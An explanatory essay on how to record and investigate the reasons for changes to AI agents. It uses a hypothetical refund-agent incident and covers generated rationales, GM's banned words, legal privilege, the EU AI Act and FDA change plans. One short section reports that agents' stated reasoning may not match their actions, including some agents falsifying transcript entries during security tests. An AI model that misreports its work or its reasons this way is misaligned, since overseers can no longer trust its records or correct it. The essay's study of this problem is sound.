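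*Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) argues against documenting every prompt, because much of a long session consists of dead ends. It recommends keeping the decisions, the reasons and the tested behaviour in project files. A developer would type one line stating a choice and the reason for it, and a command would turn it into a formatted record. This is a good use of a model because the reason still comes from a person. But an investigator may also want the dead ends, because they show which alternatives somebody tried and abandoned. A team could keep short records for everyday reading and store the transcripts for incident reviews.

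Some agents also write a plan before they start. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found that developers rarely saved these plans in public projects. Of the 85 plan files it examined, only seven were revised in later commits. An unrevised plan can mislead a maintainer if the agent departed from it, but it still shows an investigator what the agent set out to do.

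### Does an agent's reasoning explain what it did?

Investigators should not assume that an agent's written reasoning shows what produced its actions. Anthropic relied too heavily on such reasoning when it first judged its models' break-ins, and some of OpenAI's agents falsified entries in their transcripts. Both cases involved security tests, so they do not show how often a coding agent misstates its reasons for a routine change.

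Reasoning written during the work is still better evidence than an explanation requested later. An agent asked about a change a month after making it usually has no memory of the session, so unless someone gives it the transcript, it guesses the reason from the code, much as any other model would.

An investigator can sometimes test an agent's stated reason by experiment. Suppose the refund agent's stated reason for paying on 2 April was that the customer had described the damage in convincing detail. The investigator could remove the detail from the message and replay it 100 times. If the agent pays just as often, the detail probably made little difference. If the payments mostly stop, the stated reason becomes more credible, though something else may have contributed. This test is a form of ablation and requires the original model. It can't be run on people, because nobody can replay the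 payments engineer's decision of 10 March with one belief removed.

### Reasons that nobody gave

The greatest danger in all these uses is that the model will make up a plausible reason. Suppose the three people at the lamp shop had written nothing, and the investigator asks a model why the refund limit went up. The model reads the run log and the change record and replies that the shop accepted an occasional false claim in return for faster refunds. This is a sensible business reason, and it fits every fact in both records.

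That explanation would also be true of the second shop described earlier, which had the same log and change record but really had accepted the risk. In the first shop it is false, and it would lead the investigator to treat an accident as an expected consequence. A more capable model would not help, because the evidence is the same in both shops. The model can list possible reasons, but it can't tell which one is real without further evidence of what people thought.

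Argus invented reasons even though it was working from real documents. Sun and colleagues scored its summaries of alternatives for 14 commits, but human labellers had found no alternatives in 9 of them. Argus also described a need for the change in 33 commits, including 9 where the labellers had found none. Usually, the tool had misinterpreted a real sentence. In one case, it took a bug report about a debugging mode that wasn't recording certain events as the reason for a commit that only tidied up the code.

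An invented reason becomes harder to spot once someone saves it in a commit message or an ADR, because later search tools will treat it as a document. Guo proposes sharing only sessions whose code the team has reviewed, tested and accepted. This is a sensible way to filter out bad code, but a reviewer can approve a new refund limit without reading the reason attached to it, and software tests don't check whether that reason is true.

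### Sources and labels

The most direct safeguard is to link every statement in a generated account to the sentence it came from. Three of the twelve programmers who tried Argus asked for this, and the tool already stores the information needed to do it. Rekal includes such links in its answers. A link lets the investigator check the wording, date and author of the original, but it does not guarantee that the original supports the claim. The complaint about the debugging mode was a real sentence in a bug report, so a link would have led to it, but the reader would still have had to notice that it concerned a different problem.

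A generated account should therefore also separate what somebody said from what the model inferred. Suppose the support manager's only message on 3 March was "shorten prompt", but in February the manager had complained in the staff chat that customers with $15 claims were giving up at the request for a photograph. A careful account of the deletion might look like this:

| Statement | Status | Evidence |
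|---|---|---|
| The manager wanted a shorter prompt. | Stated | Message saved with the change, 3 March |
| Customers with small claims were giving up. | Stated, but the connection with the deletion is inferred | Staff chat, 24 February |
| The manager thought the $50 limit made the deletion safe. | Inferred | The limit was $50 on 3 March |
| The manager considered other solutions. | No evidence found | None |

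The last row matters because models tend to fill gaps with guesses. Rekal adds old sessions to an answer only when the search's confidence score is high enough, after Guo found that adding weak matches made good answers worse. A tool for investigators should likewise be able to report that it found no reason, and list where it looked so that a person can try elsewhere.

Drafts need a similar label showing which sentences a model wrote and who approved them. Bhave and colleagues require each change to include a description of how AI was involved, and they hold a human developer accountable for the change. An engineer's approval is weaker evidence of the reason than the engineer's own words, since a busy engineer may accept a fluent paragraph after a glance. If the engineer writes a sentence and the model only tidies it, the team should keep the original too.

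The third row of the table happens to be correct, since the manager did rely on the $50 limit. But the only evidence for it is that the limit existed, and the model would have written the same thing about a manager who had never heard of the limit. If the manager is still at the shop, the investigator should ask them why the deletion had seemed safe, before showing them the model's answer.

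## Do people write down the real reason, and does the law require it?

A language model may invent a reason for a change because it has no record of the real one. The people who made the change usually know the real reason but may still write down a different one. Some tidy it up to help later readers, and others leave out whatever could get them or their employer into trouble.

### A design made to look rational

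In *A Rational Design Process* (1986), Parnas and Clements advise software teams to write the documents they would have produced if they had worked rationally, which they call faking it. In their view, no team has ever derived a design step by step from a clear statement of what the client needs. Clients don't know exactly what they want, and designers learn facts halfway through that spoil their earlier decisions. Some choices come from an idea that somebody was keen to try, or from software the company already owned. If a team changes the system later, Parnas and Clements think it should rewrite the affected documents "to look as if the change had been the original design".

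Parnas and Clements compare this with mathematics. Mathematicians publish a polished proof, not their first attempt, because readers care whether the theorem is true, not how it was discovered. Someone who maintains a program likewise wants to understand it as it is now. As evidence, Parnas and Clements mention a requirements document for aircraft software that testers still used many years after it was written. But this is one document from a demonstration of their own method, and it mostly describes what the software must do, so its long use is weak evidence about recorded reasons.

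An investigator does want to know how the team arrived at its design. Suppose the lamp shop had followed this advice and rewritten its documents after the model swap on 17 March. They might have read, "The agent settles damage claims of up to $200 without a photograph or staff approval, so that customers get their money quickly." That describes the agent accurately and would help a new employee. But it reads like one deliberate decision, when two people had each removed half of a safeguard without knowing about the other's change. Earlier versions would help if the shop had kept them, though their writers would have polished those too.

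Parnas and Clements do preserve some of the real history by recording every alternative the team considered and rejected, with the reasons. If the payments engineer had considered requiring photographs for larger claims, but dropped the idea in the false belief that the agent already asked for them, that belief would have remained in the polished record. They also warn against leaving documentation until the end of a project, when its writers take the major decisions for granted and record only the small details they fear forgetting.

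A team can keep both kinds of document, rewriting the description of the agent whenever the agent changes and leaving the dated notes as written.

### Words to avoid at General Motors

Parnas and Clements wanted to help the reader, whereas GM had lawsuits and newspapers in mind when it taught its engineers how to write about faults. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014) includes a GM training presentation from January 2008. The order is the settlement in which GM agreed to pay the US road safety regulator $35 million for reporting its ignition-switch defect late. In twelve slides on documentation, GM told engineers to imagine each statement in a major newspaper and listed "judgment words" to avoid. The list includes lurid words such as "deathtrap" and "Hindenburg", but also "problem", "failure", "defect" and "safety".

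The slides suggest replacing "failed" with a measurement, such as a visible crack 25 mm long, which an investigator would certainly prefer. But other substitutions remove information. Replacing "problem" with "issue, condition, matter" hides how serious the engineer thought it was. GM also listed comments by employees who drove company cars as examples of what was unhelpful. One employee called something dangerous and added that it had almost caused an accident, which any investigator would want to follow up.

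The rule against "speculations" and "opinions" is the worst one for anyone recording reasons, because the expected effect of a change is a guess about the future and an assumption is often an unchecked opinion. If the payments engineer had followed this rule strictly on 10 March, they would have had to leave out the belief that false claims were unlikely. The note might then have contained only the old and new limits, which were already in the change record.

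NHTSA (2014) criticised GM for discouraging words that engineers need, and GM agreed to expressly disavow that guidance in future training. The training slides, from a session for engineers working on car interiors, are good evidence of what GM taught, but they do not show how much its engineers changed their writing.

### Lawyers and reports on cyberattacks

In the United States, a company facing a lawsuit usually has to hand over relevant documents, but two rules let it withhold some of them. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications with lawyers for legal advice, and work-product immunity covers material that people prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Companies therefore often put a lawyer in charge of the investigation after a cyberattack, and the lawyer hires the technical experts.

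Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, examined how this affects the investigation. Between 2020 and 2022 they held 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. They did not record the interviews, because early discussions showed that recording would make people uncomfortable or discourage them from taking part. At least two of the researchers attended each interview, and one took notes. They later sent everyone they had interviewed a summary of their findings and asked for corrections.

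None of the 23 lawyers in the study always encouraged the experts to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One forensic investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups". Many lawyers had become more cautious after court decisions involving Capital One and Rutter's made them less confident that they could keep such reports confidential.

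When lawyers do allow a report, they help write it. One former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want the report to call a particular server vulnerable. Lawyers also try to keep recommendations out. If a report lists nine improvements and the company makes only three, someone who sues after the next attack can point to the other six.

Several lawyers said they were less likely to want a written report when the company's security had been very poor, so the worst failures are the least likely to be recorded. Published accounts of AI failures may well have the same bias, although Schwarcz and colleagues did not study them.

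The researchers acknowledge that the study can't show how common each practice is, but it covers much of its market, with lawyers from 70% of the law firms that work with more than two major cyber insurers. Its main weakness as evidence about agents is that most of its findings concern documents written after an attack, whereas people write the reasons for a change before anything has gone wrong.

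The effect was smaller for documents written before an attack, such as security assessments. Lawyers found these hard to keep out of court, and some lawyers had the wording toned down. One told a security firm to leave an alarming assessment in draft form. But most people in the study thought the benefits of good security work far outweighed the risk that its documents would be used in a lawsuit.

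Fear of lawsuits therefore probably distorts an incident review more than it distorts a note about a refund limit. If lawyers discourage a company from writing a review, the notes from March may be the only written account of anyone's reasons. The fear of lawsuits would also affect those notes more when the possible harm was greater. An engineer might be willing to write that a false claim could cost the shop $200, but would hesitate to write that a medical agent will miss a few urgent cases.

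### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act will require some companies to record reasons. Its main documentation duties fall on providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. High-risk systems are either AI for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit checks, or AI in certain regulated products, such as safety components of lifts. The lamp shop's refund agent almost certainly falls outside both groups, but an agent that decided which customers could buy furniture on credit might well be covered.

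The European Commission's *Annex 4* requires the provider's technical documentation to include "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", the expected output, and any trade-offs the provider made to comply. The mention of assumptions is welcome because a false assumption caused the problem at the lamp shop.

When the provider changes the system later, the Annex requires only a description of relevant changes over the system's life and doesn't mention the reasons for them. If a change affects a key design choice, the provider presumably has to revise the rationale too, because Article 11 requires the documentation to be kept up to date. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current Act, shows that this duty survived the latest amendments. But a provider could update the documentation by replacing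 the old reason with a new one. Article 18 requires providers to keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, but it doesn't mention superseded versions, which an investigator would need.

Article 11 also says that the documentation must demonstrate that the system complies with the Act. The people who write it are therefore trying to satisfy an authority, and will naturally present each choice as favorably as they can. The result may be closer to the polished documents that Parnas and Clements recommend than to a note written on the day of the decision.

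The Act has separate rules for logs. High-risk systems must automatically record events throughout their lives, and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. If someone complains about a conversation eight months later, the log may therefore no longer exist. Providers also need written procedures for managing modifications. A company could use these to require a reason for every change, but the Act does not require it to.

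None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. The regulation postponed the duties for the listed uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for the regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that technical standards and national arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

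The amendments also extend the option of using a simplified form for technical documentation from small and medium-sized companies to slightly larger ones. The Commission has to design the form. If it shortens the part about design choices, it could easily drop the word "assumptions", though dropping it would save the companies very little work.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, and they can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet them. Ezell and colleagues noted that a draft of the code called for the chain of events behind a serious incident and a root cause analysis, but that the EU had not explained how to do the analysis. The final code, published in July 2025, is somewhat more specific. The analysis should describe the model's outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any safeguards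 that failed. The code does not require developers to explain why they had made earlier changes to the model. Developers who follow it should keep a changelog of how and why they update their safety report on a model, but this may not record why they changed the model itself.

*AI System Documentation* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, the US federal agency that advises on telecommunications, describes wide support for documenting design choices and changes between versions. It agrees that companies should keep these records for as long as they develop or use a system, plus some years afterwards. That would suit investigators better than the EU's ten-year retention period, which could end while a long-lived system is still in use.

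### Reasons given in advance for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closer to asking for a reason for each change. A company normally needs the agency's permission each time it significantly alters a medical device. With a predetermined change control plan, it can get permission in advance for a set of planned changes to the device's AI. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends that the plan list each change with the specific rationale for it. The plan should also explain how the company will test the change, state what result counts as a pass, and assess the benefits and risks.

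The guidance consists of recommendations, but a company that wants permission has good reason to follow them. For an investigator, such a plan has two advantages over most internal notes. The company wrote its reasons before making the change, so it couldn't have known about any incident the change would cause. The FDA also has a copy that the company can't quietly edit.

The approach suits changes that a company can foresee, such as retraining a model on new scans. It would suit the lamp shop less well, since nobody there would have planned months ahead to delete one line from a prompt. Article 13 of the AI Act similarly requires the instructions for a high-risk system to list any changes that the provider determined in advance, but it does not mention the reasons for them.

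### Making candid notes more likely

Requiring people to give a reason doesn't ensure that they give the real one. They are more likely to be candid if they don't expect to suffer for it. Under the consent order, GM must keep a process through which employees can report safety concerns, and must rigorously enforce its policy against retaliation. Most of the order's duties lasted three years, but this one has no end date. Like Etsy's blameless post-mortems, it protects employees from punishment by their own company. The company could still be sued, so its lawyers would still have a reason to edit what employees write.

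Schwarcz and colleagues try to change the lawyers' incentives by proposing a new privilege for a company's work in responding to a cyberattack. The privilege would survive if the company shared that work with insurers or regulators. In return, the company would have to disclose standard facts about the attack, so that people could still hold it responsible. They exclude documents from before the attack because they found little evidence that fear of disclosure was distorting those documents.

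A similar rule for AI agents would make it safer to write a frank incident review, but a court could still see the notes from March. That seems a fair compromise, because those notes may be the only evidence that a company knew about a danger and went ahead, and people harmed by an agent have a strong claim to see them. Schwarcz and colleagues also suggest limiting the use of a company's later repairs as proof that it was at fault, as US courts already do for physical safety measures. The shop could then restore the line about photographs, and explain why, without giving someone suing it an argument.

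Notes also need protection from later editing. Software can make edits detectable with a hash, a short code calculated from a text. Changing even one letter of the text changes the hash. Suppose each entry in the shop's log includes the hash of the entry before it. If somebody rewrites the support manager's note of 3 March, its hash will no longer match the one stored in the 10 March entry. Git, the most widely used version-control program, links saved changes this way.

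Someone who controls the whole log could still change an entry and recalculate every later hash. If the shop sent its newest hash to its accountant each week, the accountant could prove that older entries had been rewritten, without seeing the notes. The shop would add corrections as new entries. This wouldn't make the original note honest, and some people may write more guardedly if they know they can never remove a sentence.

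An easier improvement is to record a checkable prediction of the change's effect next to the reason. The payments engineer might have written, "By 30 April, customers wait less than a day for a refund, and fewer than 1 in 100 refunds go to false claims." At the end of April a colleague could compare both figures with the payment records, which they could not do with "improve the customer experience". A prediction can also reveal a purpose that the stated reason hides. If the manager had given the reason as "shorten prompt" but predicted that fewer customers with $15 claims would give up, the investigator would know what the deletion was for.

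A cautious lawyer may also be less likely to object to forecasts of this kind, since they consist of numbers and dates, like the measurements GM wanted from its engineers. They work best for effects that show up over many cases. One false claim for a $180 lamp would have been compatible with a rate below 1 in 100, so the forecast would not have warned the shop about it. If managers punish people for missed forecasts, engineers will learn to make predictions that can't fail. An engineer can also make an honest forecast and still conceal a motive. Someone who raises the refund limit to earn a bonus for faster service can truthfully predict a shorter queue without mentioning the bonus.
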